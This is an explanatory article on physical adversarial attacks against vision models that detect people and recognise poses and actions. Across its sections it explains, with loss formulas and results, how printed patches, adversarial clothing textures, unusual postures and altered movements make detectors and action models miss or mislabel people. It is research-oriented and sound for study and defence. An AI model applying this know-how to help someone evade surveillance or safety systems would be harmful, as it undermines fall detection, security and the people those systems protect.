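# Physical attacks on AI models that recognise human pose, movement and gesture

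## How do machines read bodies and movements, and what is a physical attack on them?

Human action recognition is the part of computer vision that assigns labels such as "walking", "drinking" or "falling" to what people do in front of a camera. It often builds on person detection, which finds the people in an image, and pose estimation, which locates their joints. In a physical attack, the attacker tries to cause a wrong output by changing something in the scene, such as a person's clothes or way of moving, rather than altering the recorded data. The system's own camera records the change and passes it to the models.

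Action recognition has a wide range of uses. *Human Action Recognition from Point Clouds over Time* (2025) lists detecting violence, detecting falls among elderly people, and driving, where a car's software has to interpret what people on the road are doing. *BikeActions* (2026) provides a benchmark for a similar traffic problem, centred on cyclists. According to *Toward Universal Skeleton-Based Action Recognition across Heterogeneous Skeletons and Open Vocabularies* (2026), robots need action recognition to interpret gestures, postures and intentions. The paper also mentions rehabilitation and smart homes. *3D Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds virtual reality and human-computer interaction, including control by gesture.

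### From the camera to the label

Suppose a person trips in the living room while a fall-detection camera is running. Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER-Activities*, built and tested a pipeline for this situation. On each video frame, a person detector (YOLOv8x) draws a box around the person. A pose estimator (ViTPose) takes the part of the image inside the box and outputs keypoints such as the wrists, elbows, hips and knees. Pose estimators of this type usually compute a heatmap, which is a grid of scores over the image, for each keypoint. The highest score gives the keypoint's position and a confidence value. The keypoints from successive frames form a skeleton sequence. An action model takes 48 frames of this sequence at a time, just under two seconds at 25 frames per second, and outputs a label for the middle of that window. The window then slides forward and the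 process repeats.

A skeleton sequence is a list X₁, X₂, …, X_T with one entry per frame, and each entry holds the two or three coordinates of each of J joints. With 17 keypoints in two dimensions, a window of 48 frames comes to 1,632 numbers. The action model receives only these numbers, with no image of the person's face, shirt or furniture. Many models also use quantities derived from them. Liu and colleagues define a bone as the difference between the positions of two connected joints, and joint motion as the difference between a joint's positions in two successive frames. An error in the wrist's position in a single frame therefore changes several inputs.

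Engineers call a pose estimator "top-down" if it finds the box first and then the joints. Some other estimators find all the joints in the image first and then group them into people, while others find people and joints in one pass.

### Pixels or skeletons

Some action recognition models are skeleton-based and take only joint positions as input. Others are pixel-based and take the video frames, so they learn from colour, texture, objects and background as well as from movement.

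The standard design for recognising actions from skeletons goes back to *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018). It treats the sequence of skeletons as a graph with joints as nodes. Edges link joints connected by a bone within a frame, and link each joint to itself in the next frame. Each layer of the network recomputes the values at a joint as a weighted sum over the joint and its neighbours in space and time. After several layers, the values at the wrist also reflect the elbow, the shoulder and what the arm was doing a moment earlier. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each action.

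Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, proposed a different input for the same task. They drew each keypoint as a blurred spot in a small image, stacked these images over time, and applied a network of the type used for video. They chose this design partly for robustness. When they deleted one arm or leg keypoint from every frame of gymnastics videos, the accuracy of a leading graph model fell from 92.0% to 77.7%, while their own model lost less than one percentage point. A graph model trained on incomplete skeletons kept 90.6% accuracy, so the weakness came partly from training. The gap between the designs was also smaller when Lamsal and colleagues tested laboratory-trained models in a real home. The spot-based model had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed actions and false alarms, of 79.3%, compared with 77.7% for the best graph model.

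Neither skeleton-based nor pixel-based models are better at every task. On Kinetics400, a collection of web videos with 400 action classes, Duan and colleagues reached 47.7% from skeletons alone, while the best pixel-based model at the time reached 84.9%. Many of those actions probably depend on an object or a place that a skeleton leaves out. In fall detection, however, the best pixel-based model that Lamsal and colleagues tried dropped from 80.3% to 48.7% when moved from laboratory to home, and two others almost stopped detecting falls. Those models used fixed, pretrained image features with a simple classifier on top, so the result may not hold for pixel-based models trained in full for the task.

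The choice matters for security because it determines which changes can reach the action model. A pattern printed on a shirt reaches a pixel-based model directly but never reaches a skeleton-based one. However, the person detector and pose estimator that run before the skeleton-based model both work on pixels, and an error in either one changes the skeleton.

### How an error travels

In a top-down pipeline, the pose estimator processes only what is inside the detector's box. If the detector misses the person, there is no skeleton for that frame, and a badly placed box tends to produce wrong joints too. Lamsal and colleagues traced most of their system's failures on outside footage to missed people and poor poses behind obstacles, with no attacker involved. Duan and colleagues measured the effect of the boxes alone. A graph model trained on poses from hand-marked boxes fell to 78.5% when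 the test poses came from automatic tracking.

Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation*, deliberately caused errors in pose estimation and measured their effect on action recognition. They added noise of limited strength to stored frames of sports videos, chosen to move the estimated pose as far as possible from the pose in the clean frame. With one top-down pose estimator, based on ResNet-50, lost detections rose from 4.91 to 16.32 per video. The accuracy of the action model that used the poses fell from 79.03% to 72.85%, whereas random noise under the same limit lowered it only to 78.06%.

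The researchers then repeated the test with the boxes from the clean frames, so that the attack could not affect the detector. The loss of pose quality shrank from 0.1316 to 0.0535 on Object Keypoint Similarity, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two poses agree, which means more than half of the damage had come through the detector. The largest fall in action accuracy, from 71.73% to 57.87%, occurred with a one-pass pose estimator, though random noise alone produced nearly half of that fall. The action model was also off the shelf and not trained on these videos, and the videos whose label changed tended to have poorer poses before the attack began. The experiment shows that errors pass from stage to stage, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a well-matched system would lose.

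### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong output. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the modern method to 2013, when two groups independently found how to compute such inputs. The method is training in reverse. Training adjusts the model so that its error on given inputs falls; the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the input so that the error rises. If f is the model, x the input, y the correct label and L a measure of error, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

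maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε caps the size of the change. For an image, the attacker calculates how the error would respond to a slight brightening of each pixel, shifts every pixel a little in the harmful direction, trims any shift that exceeds the cap, and repeats. No single pixel changes much, but thousands of small shifts push the output the same way.

That calculation needs the model's internal parameters, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs and must search by trial and error, which can take many queries. Mroczek and Kepski allowed up to 902 for each video frame. Someone who walks past a stranger's camera sees none of the model's outputs and has to rely on transfer, which means building the attack on their own model and hoping it also works on the unknown one. It often does, and one explanation from Vassilev and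 colleagues is that different models learn partly the same boundaries between classes.

A backdoor requires earlier access, because the attacker must tamper with the training data or the model so that it gives a hidden response to a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor. An adversarial example, by contrast, exploits a model that nobody has tampered with.

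Researchers usually summarise results as an attack success rate. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, define it over the cases that the model got right before the attack. If there were N of these and the model still gets k right under attack, the rate is 1 − k/N. Papers differ in what they count as a case, which may be a frame, a video or a person. If a detector misses someone in 70% of frames, the rate per frame is 70%, but an alarm that needs only one detection will probably still go off. A fall detector that needs two seconds of unbroken skeleton data might fail even if the attack succeeded in far fewer frames.

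### What changes when the attack is physical

A physical attack has to survive two steps that a digital attack skips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the attacked input as

x + R(M(δ), c),

where M stands for manufacturing the pattern, R for the sensor's recording of it, and c for the conditions at that moment, such as light, distance and angle. The attacker controls δ and some of M. The rest belongs to the scene and to the owner of the camera.

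Printing loses fine detail and cameras lose more, so the nearly invisible changes used in digital attacks tend to disappear. Physical attackers therefore drop the tight cap on δ and use visible patterns, which must be printable and perhaps not too odd. Patterns are also harder to design for people than for road signs. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) point out that a body bends, turns and partly hides itself, and that several cameras may record it at once. Their general recipe is to optimise a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views (expectation over transformation), with a penalty for colours and edges that a printer cannot reproduce. When the attack is a movement, the constraint is instead the motion manifold, the set of movements that a human body can naturally make.

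### Four levels of evidence

Published attacks differ greatly in how close their tests came to using a real camera and a real person. The table lists the four levels that the following sections use.

| Level | What the researcher does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-data edit | Changes the pixels or joint coordinates of a recording | Whether anyone could produce the change in front of a camera |
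| Simulation | Adds a pattern, light or movement to recorded or virtual people by computer | Printing, cloth, real lenses and real bodies |
| Controlled physical test | Prints or performs the attack and films it, often with few people and places | Other cameras and surroundings, and the rest of a working system |
| Deployed-system test | Tries the attack on a product or installation in actual use | Other products, and later versions of the same one |

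An attack that succeeds at one level is worth trying at the next, but it may not work there. Wang and colleagues observe that physical attacks generally also work digitally, while digital attacks often lose their effect in the physical world. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that attackers can rarely edit a model's input directly outside the laboratory. Physical methods nevertheless grew out of work that assumed they could. Success in a controlled test may not carry over to a real surveillance installation either, because fooling one detector defeats only one component. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), these installations typically combine detection with tracking and identity matching, and often add a thermal camera.

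Evidence from deployed systems is scarce, and the best-known cases involve tasks other than recognising pose, movement or gesture. Wei and colleagues describe an attack on product recognition at the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD that caused a large drop in accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-verification steps in the second half of 2020, whether or not they succeeded. People used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of somebody else, which are all cruder methods than an optimised pattern.

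### What the person changes, and why

Attacks on models of the body also differ in what the person alters. They can change their clothing, including anything patterned that they wear or carry, their posture or movement, or the signal between body and sensor. As examples of changing the signal, Nguyen and colleagues mention using a flickering LED against action recognition, and Wei and colleagues describe small bulbs that show up as bright spots on a thermal camera. Tampering with the camera is a separate category because it requires access to the equipment. A pattern or light has to cause an error in a model that works on pixels or other raw sensor data. But an altered movement can reach the action model even when the detector and pose estimator work perfectly, because the skeleton they produce correctly records what the person did.

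The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's aim. A person may want to avoid detection, so that the detector draws no box around them, or may want the system to give them any wrong label, which researchers call an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, such as "falling" for someone who is sitting down, and Wei and colleagues consider it more difficult than an untargeted one. Avoiding detection has the widest effect in a top-down pipeline, where a person without a box gets no skeleton or action label. A pixel-based model that takes in the whole frame does not depend on a detector, so it may still label the action of a person whom a detector would have missed.

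## Can unusual posture or movement defeat a model without any optimisation?

The best-known attempt to get past a person detector without any computation comes from the US military. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, as part of its Squad X programme. Phil Root, a deputy director at the agency, described a test of the system to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who recounted it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they had to touch the robot without being detected.

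All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) quotes Root as saying that the Marine with the tree "walked like a fir tree". The press accounts of the book don't describe how the other three succeeded.

The test used a real sensor, but the evidence for it is an insider's recollection, with no published footage or detection scores. It is also unclear whether the system would have detected a Marine who walked up to it normally that day, so a poorly working detector could explain the result as well as the Marines' ingenuity. Scharre told Task and Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The box and the tree also provide little evidence about posture,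 because they hid the body. Only the two somersaulting Marines left their bodies in view and relied on unusual movement.

### Why a detector can miss an unfamiliar body

Training a person detector only reduces its average error on the training images, so postures absent from those images don't affect what it learns. If nearly everyone in the images is upright, the detector may achieve a low error by relying on features such as a head above shoulders and two legs below. A curled-up body has few of these features, so its score may fall below the threshold at which the detector draws a box. Scharre calls this mismatch between training data and later input distributional shift.

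Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, tested directly whether detectors miss people in a posture absent from their training data. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, using a laser scanner, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They then trained ten detectors twice, once on all the data and once with everyone lying down removed. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that drops with both missed people and false alarms. On people lying down, the detectors scored between 1.6 and 23.8 after full training, and between 0 and 0.3 after the restricted training. Detectors that combined all three sensors failed in the same way, so thermal images did not make up for the missing examples.

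The best detector's overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4, even though its score on lying people fell from 18.4 to 0.2. However, the measure counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough in three dimensions, so the detector may have detected some of the lying people but placed their boxes badly. That would still be enough to raise an alarm.

Common training collections have a milder form of the same gap. Ono (2025), in *HitoMi-Cam*, cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, a standard image collection for training detectors, are upright. In his simulated rescue scene, the best conventional detector reached an average precision of 53.8%, compared with 93.5% for his method, which recognises clothing fabric by the light it reflects and does not use body shape.

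Posture is hard to separate from size, since a crouching person takes up less of the image. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) used computer simulation to render the same construction scenes with people standing upright and with the same people in postures taken from a library of real images, keeping the camera and lighting fixed. The detector found 54.6% of the upright people and about 17 percentage points fewer in the other postures. In a subset of 130 people with little overlap between them, the gap was 29 points. It was still 18 points after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same height in the image.

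This detector was weak and had been fine-tuned on only 200 construction images. Replacing the original human figures with different upright ones changed its detection rate as much as changing the posture did. The experiment therefore supports an effect of posture but does not show how large that effect would be in a good detector. Smaller differences in stance can matter too. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors for cars, reports that the detectors missed people with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent.

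### How this differs from an optimised attack

A Marine who somersaults towards a sensor has no copy of the model, sends it no queries and follows no gradient. He guesses that the movement will fool the model, and learns whether he was right only when an alarm sounds or fails to sound. Unlike the small, calculated changes of an optimised attack, the somersault is a large, arbitrary change, and it works only if the training data happen to lack similar movements. Someone may hope to go undetected this way, but would have trouble making a model output one chosen label.

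The same failure can happen with people who are not trying to deceive anyone, such as a worker kneeling behind a pile of material or a person who has fallen. Posture also affects how well adversarial clothing works, although the pattern on the clothing is the main cause of the error.

### Ordinary arms on unfamiliar legs

An unusual posture may also confuse a skeleton-based action model even when every joint is located correctly. Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bones of Contention* with an attack called ISAAC-NR. They took 500 sequences from NTU120, a collection of 120 action classes recorded with Kinect depth cameras. Most of these actions, such as drinking, depend on the upper body. The researchers kept the upper body unchanged, replaced the legs with those of someone sitting, crouching, kneeling or half-kneeling, and then repositioned and rescaled the combined skeleton. A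 person would still label an altered drinking sequence "drinking", and a sound model should too.

Six graph-based models gave a wrong label in about 21% of cases on average under an attack that used no information about the models and sent them no queries. The rate was 5% to 7% for ST-GCN, the 2018 graph network by Yan, Xiong and Lin, but 33% to 37% for MS-G3D, a later design with similar accuracy on ordinary data. Higher accuracy on the usual test evidently does not guarantee that a model relies on the relevant joints.

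The choice of posture made almost no difference. Averaged over the six models, all four replacements succeeded in 20% to 21% of cases. One explanation is that the models had learned to associate actions with the leg positions that usually accompany them, so any departure did similar harm. Another is that joining two recordings caused some of the errors by leaving traces at the hips that no real movement would have. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody performed the movements.

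Under the levels of evidence set out earlier, this is a stored-data edit. A person who really crouches while drinking also leans forward, shifts their weight and holds their arms a little differently. A depth camera may also fail to capture the folded legs. These effects could make the attack stronger or weaker. Cao and colleagues suggest that someone under surveillance could try to mislead a model by changing leg posture frequently, but that remains untested. An attacker who gets a single attempt also could not rely on a success rate of one in five. The paper's other attack, ISAAC-K, uses optimisation to find small changes to selected joints and succeeds far more often.

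### When the setting outweighs the body

A different weakness of pixel-based action models is that they can often guess an action without using much information about the person. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) painted grey boxes over the people in the Kinetics videos and trained a video network on what was left. The network chose the right one of 400 actions in 65.7% of unaltered test videos, compared with 74.5% for the same network trained on unaltered videos. Some people probably remained visible in the training videos, since the software that located them found nobody in 15.3% of the videos. Even so, an object or setting, such as a tractor or a long-jump pit, was often enough to identify the action.

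The researchers then collected 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, usually without the object or the normal setting. The network trained on ordinary videos classified 8.6% of them correctly. In one clip, a man pretended to play the piano on a table covered with a cloth, and the network classified this as "massaging back". A model built on features from a pose estimator did better but reached only 14.2%. Its advantage came from actions with large objects, such as archery. For actions with small objects or none, the pixel-based network did slightly better, probably because it had learned to use the hands and face.

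Reliance on context explains only part of the low scores. Mimes exaggerate, and many of the 400 labels, such as those for eating different foods, are hard to tell apart without the object. Training the pose-based model on only the 50 relevant actions raised its accuracy to 25.1%.

Newer models do better on mimed actions, but they still rely heavily on the setting. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested InternVL3, a family of models that answer questions about video. The largest version picked the right answer from five options for 66.6% of the Mimetics clips. In videos that placed a person performing one action against the background of another, it named the person's action 45.7% of the time and the background's action 48.4% of the time. A version about a tenth of the size named the background's action 48.8% of the time, so greater size had not removed the bias.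 Supplying more frames from each video reduced it.

In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025), Cho, Lin and colleagues separated movement from setting more cleanly. They recorded actors with motion capture, transferred the movements to an animated character and then changed only the background. Given four possible answers, people were right 99.6% of the time on a blank background, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right 52.3% of the time. The model's accuracy rose to 68.6% with a matching background, such as a basketball court for a mimed shot, and fell to 37.2% with a misleading one. People's accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. The animated figures may have put the models at some disadvantage, but that would not explain why accuracy changed so much with the background.

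A model can also label a video with an action that nobody is performing. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tested 20 models on videos with the usual people, objects and places but without the action itself, such as a person near a piano who is not playing. The models chose from 11 answers, including "None". Most were right more than 90% of the time when the action took place, but when it did not, most scored between 20% and 35%, and the best reached 51.5%. Human viewers reached 86.6%, though they had the easier task of judging whether one named action was absent. The answer options contributed to the errors, since accuracy rose considerably when the researchers removed the tempting wrong answer.

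A person may therefore be able to influence the model's label through their location and the objects around them, without moving unusually. Most models in these newer tests date from 2024 and 2025, and many are small. None of the tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Would more varied training data solve the problem?

Developers can fill gaps in the training data, but this seems to only partly fix these failures. In the experiment by Kramer and colleagues, adding examples of lying people raised the scores on them from almost nothing, which suggests that detectors need examples of a posture to detect it. But the detector that did best on lying people still scored only 23.8 on them, compared with 62.5 on people walking.

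Changes to training have partly reduced the other weaknesses, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. In 2019, *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* proposed penalising a model during training if its internal features revealed the type of scene, or if it could still identify the action after the person had been masked out. Zhou and colleagues added training videos with the person pasted onto an unrelated background. On test videos with swapped backgrounds, this reduced how often a standard network predicted the background's action from 23.4% to 14.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary videos also fell, from 49.9% to 46.6%, because the setting is often a useful clue. Cao and colleagues retrained one skeleton model on sequences in which the legs had been replaced with seated ones. The attack's success rate only fell from 18% to 12%, even though the defender knew the attack in advance, which is close to the best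 case for a defence.

Collecting more footage may not make the training data more varied. Developers often use software to label body joints and discard low-confidence examples. Agarwal and colleagues examined such a filter and found signs that it rejected kneeling and deeply bent workers more often than others. They identified these postures in four ways and found that, depending on the method, such examples passed the filter at 26% to 66% of the rate for other postures. The exact figures are uncertain because none of the methods is fully reliable on the rejected images. The researchers propose keeping a correct box around a worker for training the detector even when the joint positions are doubtful, but they have not yet tested whether this improves detection.

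More varied training data is probably the best remedy for accidental failures, because developers can find out which postures occur at a building site or in a care home and collect examples of them. Deliberate attackers are harder to prepare for, since they choose their movements after training has ended and can combine them with objects that hide the body. Developers could easily add somersaults to a training set, but only if someone had thought of them first. Broader data would still help against attackers who cannot test the system beforehand, because they have to guess which movements will defeat it and would be less likely to guess correctly.

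## How is a printed pattern kept working on a body that bends and turns?

Researchers who design patterns to fool cameras have mostly targeted the person detector, because every later stage of a top-down pipeline depends on the box it draws around each person. The main methods date from 2017 to 2023 and are now outdated, since newer detectors have replaced the ones they fooled. Research on these patterns continues, for example in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026).

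An early adversarial patch was a sticker for fooling an image classifier, which gives a whole picture one label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed the sticker on a table with a banana, and the classifier's answer changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. Detectors are harder to fool. A detector usually scores hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes for each object, keeps the highest-scoring one and discards its near-duplicates (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019, *Making an Invisibility Cloak*). If a pattern suppresses only the best box, the next best takes its place, so the pattern has to suppress all of them at once.

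### Lowering the detector's scores

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of their body. They targeted the detector YOLOv2, which divides an image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object at all, and a score for each class, such as "person" or "dog". The researchers pasted the patch onto people in photographs and adjusted its pixels to minimise

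L = L_obj + α·L_nps + β·L_tv.

The first term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. Once the optimisation has lowered the score of the highest-scoring box below that of another box, the next steps lower the other box's score.

The other two terms make the patch suitable for printing. If p is the colour of a pixel and C is the set of colours that a printer can produce, then

L_nps = Σ_p min_{c∈C} |p − c|

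adds up how far each pixel is from the nearest printable colour. The last term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²).

It is low when colours change gradually and high for fine speckle. The weights α and β determine how much attack strength the designer gives up for a smoother, more printable patch.

With the patch pasted onto test photographs, YOLOv2 detected only 26.5% of the people it had detected before. With a patch of random noise, it still detected 87.1%, so the patch did much more than cover part of the body. A patch designed to lower only the "person" score left 77.6% of people detected. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it generally worked when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

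### Averaging over many views

A patch optimised for one exact view may stop working if the person tilts it or the light changes. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for image classifiers. For a patch on a person, the attacker looks for the pattern P that will

minimise E_{x∼X, t∼T} [ S(A(P, x, t)) ].

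Here x is a photograph from a collection X, and t is a set of conditions, such as rotation, size and brightness, drawn at random from a chosen range T. A alters the pattern to match t and pastes it into the photograph. S is the detector's score for the person, and E is the average over all photographs and conditions.

A computer cannot try every combination, so each step of the optimisation draws a few at random, calculates how each pixel affects their average score, and adjusts the pattern slightly. A change that lowers the score in one view but raises it by the same amount across the others leaves the average unchanged. Over many steps, the pattern keeps the features that lower the score under most conditions.

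Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it "rifle". The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and labelled the turtle correctly in only two. However, the method protects a pattern only against conditions similar to those simulated, and a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance. Thys and colleagues simulated rotations of up to 20 degrees and changes in size, brightness, contrast and noise, which was a reasonable model of a stiff card but not of a shirt.

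### Wrinkles in the cloth

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a T-shirt with a patch made by Thys and colleagues' method. The patch fooled YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. To design a better pattern, they measured how a shirt deforms. They filmed people moving in a shirt with a printed checkerboard and used software to find the corners of its squares in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames showed how each part of the cloth had moved.

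They then used a thin plate spline to estimate the movement of the cloth between the corners. The name comes from the way a thin metal sheet bends when someone fixes it at certain points. For a point q with coordinates (u, v), the formula for its shift in one direction is

Δ(q) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σ_i c_i·U(‖q_i − q‖), with U(r) = r² log r.

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly. The sum adds uneven bending, and each corner q_i contributes a term that depends on its distance from q. The researchers solved linear equations for the coefficients so that the formula reproduced the observed shifts of the corners, separately for horizontal and vertical movement. During optimisation, they applied these warps to the pattern along with the usual changes in size and light. They also replaced the penalty for unprintable colours with a formula that predicts how each colour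 will look once printed, which they fitted to 960 pairs of digital and printed colours.

The resulting pattern succeeded against YOLOv2 in 74% of frames when the researchers added it digitally and in 57% when people wore the printed shirt. Without the spline, the same method reached 48% and 37% respectively. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a companion in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where detection was poor in general. Against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, the shirt designed for that detector reached 61% digitally and 47% physically.

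The shirt's success depended on how much of the pattern the camera could record. It worked well up to about 20 degrees from a frontal view and up to 4 metres from the camera, but much less well at 30 degrees. Beyond 7 metres, the pattern was unclear in the image. In a separate test at close range, the success rate was 63% for running on the spot, 53% for crouching and 32% for sitting, where the body hid more of the shirt.

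Wu and colleagues also tried spline warping, but it made their shirts less effective, perhaps because it made the optimisation harder. The two results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their warps from real cloth movements and Wu and colleagues used random ones, but neither team tested this.

Other evidence supports simulating deformation in some form. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) stretched and distorted their patterns during optimisation and placed them on up to eight areas of a person's clothing and accessories. They attacked both stages of Faster R-CNN, reducing the number of good region proposals and pushing the final label towards "dog" or "bird". In virtual scenes, the detector correctly labelled 7% of standing figures with these patterns, compared with 66% when the researchers left out the simulated deformation.

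Huang and colleagues then photographed volunteers wearing the patterns. The detector recognised 17% of them as people when they stood and 22% when they sat, compared with 100% in their normal clothes. In video of volunteers walking towards the camera and changing posture, it recognised them in 15% to 34% of frames, depending on the scene. Motion blur and poor light weakened the attack. In many of the detector's failures, it still drew a box but labelled the person "dog", which would defeat a pipeline that passes on only boxes labelled "person".

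### Patterns for every side of the body

A patch on the chest is of little use when the wearer turns away. Even when copies of the patch cover the garment, a camera often records fragments of several copies and no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. In their digital tests, the patch by Thys and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 35.2 when the whole patch was visible, but random cut-outs from a tiled version lowered it only to 82.7.

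Their solution, AdvTexture, is a repeating texture in which any large enough piece should fool the detector. They first trained a pattern-generating network that applies the same operations at every position. If random pieces of its output fool the detector, a larger sheet from the same network should do so everywhere. They then searched for the best small block of input values to repeat across the sheet. They treated the block's left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom, so the search included pieces that crossed the joins, and the finished texture has no seams where it stops working. Random cut-outs from it lowered average precision to 36.2, almost as far as the intact patch did.

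Three people wore garments made from the cloth and turned in a full circle 2 metres from a camera. Against YOLOv2, the average success rate over nine settings of the detector's confidence threshold was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothing with random colours. The attack almost always worked from the front and back but was weaker from the side, where the camera recorded less cloth.

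### Clothing on a virtual body

AdvTexture is conspicuous, and its designers did not model the shape of the body. Some of the same researchers addressed both problems in a later project, AdvCaT, described in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023). The team built virtual people wearing T-shirts and trousers and rendered them from many angles against photographs of real places. They could calculate how each point on the cloth affected the rendered image, and so trace the detector's score back to the pattern.

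To make the pattern look like ordinary camouflage, the researchers limited it to a few colours and gave each colour a set of movable points. Each spot on the cloth usually takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces irregular patches. The optimisation mainly moves the points, which changes the shapes of the patches. In a survey of 93 people, the T-shirt scored 4.89 out of 7 for looking natural, while the two ordinary designs scored 5.05 and 6.08.

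Simulating wrinkles was difficult because a tailor cuts a shirt from flat pieces. The edges of the front and back panels meet at a seam on the body but lie far apart on the flat cutting plan. If the software warps the plan directly, colours from the back or from the empty space between pieces can appear on the chest. The researchers therefore made a second map in which points that touch on the body lie next to each other. They warped the pattern on this map and transferred the result to the cutting plan. They also bent the virtual body and clothes in three dimensions.

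In tests with real clothes, the pattern optimised with these deformations fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of cases, compared with 19.3% for a pattern optimised without them and 0% for random camouflage. This suggests that full-body patterns of this kind need to be optimised with realistic deformations, although only three actors took part in the tests.

Hu, Chu and colleagues also found that a common way of measuring an attack's success can exaggerate it. Many researchers count a person as detected only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A detector may draw a much larger box around the person, which counts as a miss even though it would probably still raise an alarm. In a digital test on Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture succeeded almost 100% of the time with the usual threshold of one half, but only 21.7% of the time with a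 threshold of one tenth. AdvCaT stayed above 99% with both. The success rates for AdvTexture garments used the usual threshold, so they probably overstate how often the detector failed to find the wearer.

### Posters held upside down

Covering part of a body can confuse a detector even if the pattern has no special effect. Wu and colleagues tested for this with several control patches. On ordinary photographs, YOLOv2 had an average precision of 63.6 for people. Pasting a plain grey patch on each person reduced it to 48.0, and a crop from a Georges Seurat painting that resembled the optimised pattern reduced it only slightly further, to 43.4. The optimised pattern reduced it to 10.7, so covering the body explained less than a third of that loss.

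The researchers then printed the patterns as posters and took 630 photographs of them and the controls at 15 locations. As one control, they held the best pattern upside down, which kept its colours, shapes and scale, but it performed poorly. Wu and colleagues concluded that the pattern exploits specialised behaviour the detector has learned, because a general weakness to busy designs would have made both orientations effective.

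Even when upright, the posters were less effective than the digital patches. To find out why, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" had no moving body or cloth, yet their patches worked only slightly better than the posters. The researchers attributed most of the loss to camera effects such as pixelation, compression and automatic image processing.

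The last step was to print the patterns on clothing. In photographs taken at ten locations, the best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. This measure is stricter than some of the others because it counts a success only when the detector drew no box for the person. The sweatshirts worked poorly against other detectors.

### Why the patterns work

The controls show that the pattern's particular arrangement matters. Wu and colleagues also found that the pattern lowers the detector's objectness scores where the person appears in the image. It is less clear why a network responds this way, and according to *DOEPatch* (2023), no comprehensive explanation existed at the time.

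Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier, which has to choose one label for the whole image, learns to pick out the most prominent item, and that a patch can be optimised to be more prominent than any real object. They expected a detector to label a toaster patch "toaster" and process the rest of the image normally. But Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, designed a different kind of patch that made YOLOv3 miss nearly every object in an image, even those far from the patch, possibly because the score at each position in such a network depends on a large surrounding area.

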